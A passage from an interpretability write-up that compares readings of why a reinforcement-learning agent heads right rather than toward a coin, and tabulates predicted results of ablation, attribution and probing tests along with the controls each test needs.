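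Several of these readings can be true of the same network. The critic might respond only to a coin beside a wall while the actor runs right out of habit, which fits most of the evidence on the Hilton network. A weak pull toward the coin can also coexist with a strong rightward habit, but then the actor does more than move right and handle obstacles. Other readings are incompatible. An actor that ignores the coin can't also be weakly drawn to it, and if the network makes no use of its information about the coin, the critic can't be using it.

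The table gives predictions for three tests, which are inferences from the readings, not published results. The first test removes the coin direction and records the value estimate and the agent's path on levels where the coin has been moved. The attribution test uses differences between the actor's scores in a scene where the coin is in the middle of a level and no end wall is in view.

| Reading | Removing the coin direction | Attributing "right" and "jump" to the coin | Decoding the coin's position on moved-coin levels |
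|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for a coin beside a wall | Little change unless the coin is near a wall | About zero | Poor from this feature when no wall is near |
| Cue for the critic | Lower estimate when a coin is in view; same path | About zero | Good |
| Weak pull | Slightly fewer coins collected | Small, and dependent on where the coin is | Good |
| Idle information | No change in the estimate or the path | About zero | Good |
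| Habit without a goal | Same path; no prediction for the estimate | About zero | No prediction |

The removal test needs a control because the coin direction also carries information about speed. Using Elazar and colleagues' controls, an experimenter could remove other directions for comparison, then supply the speed separately and retrain the later layers to see whether the agent's performance recovers. This retraining should use only ordinary levels, since the actor could learn to go for coins if some of them were away from their usual place.

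The decoding test has a similar problem, because a probe trained on ordinary levels can locate the coin by finding the end wall. The probe should therefore be trained on some levels where the coin has been moved and tested on others, then compared with a probe trained on an untrained network. Even then, accurate decoding wouldn't show whether the critic uses the coin information to estimate value, whether it weakly draws the agent toward the coin, or whether it goes unused.

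These tests could rule out some of the alternatives to a habit, but they couldn't confirm a habit, because they all measure what the network does with the coin. Direct evidence for a habit would have to come from images without a coin and from situations where going right no longer leads to the end of the level.
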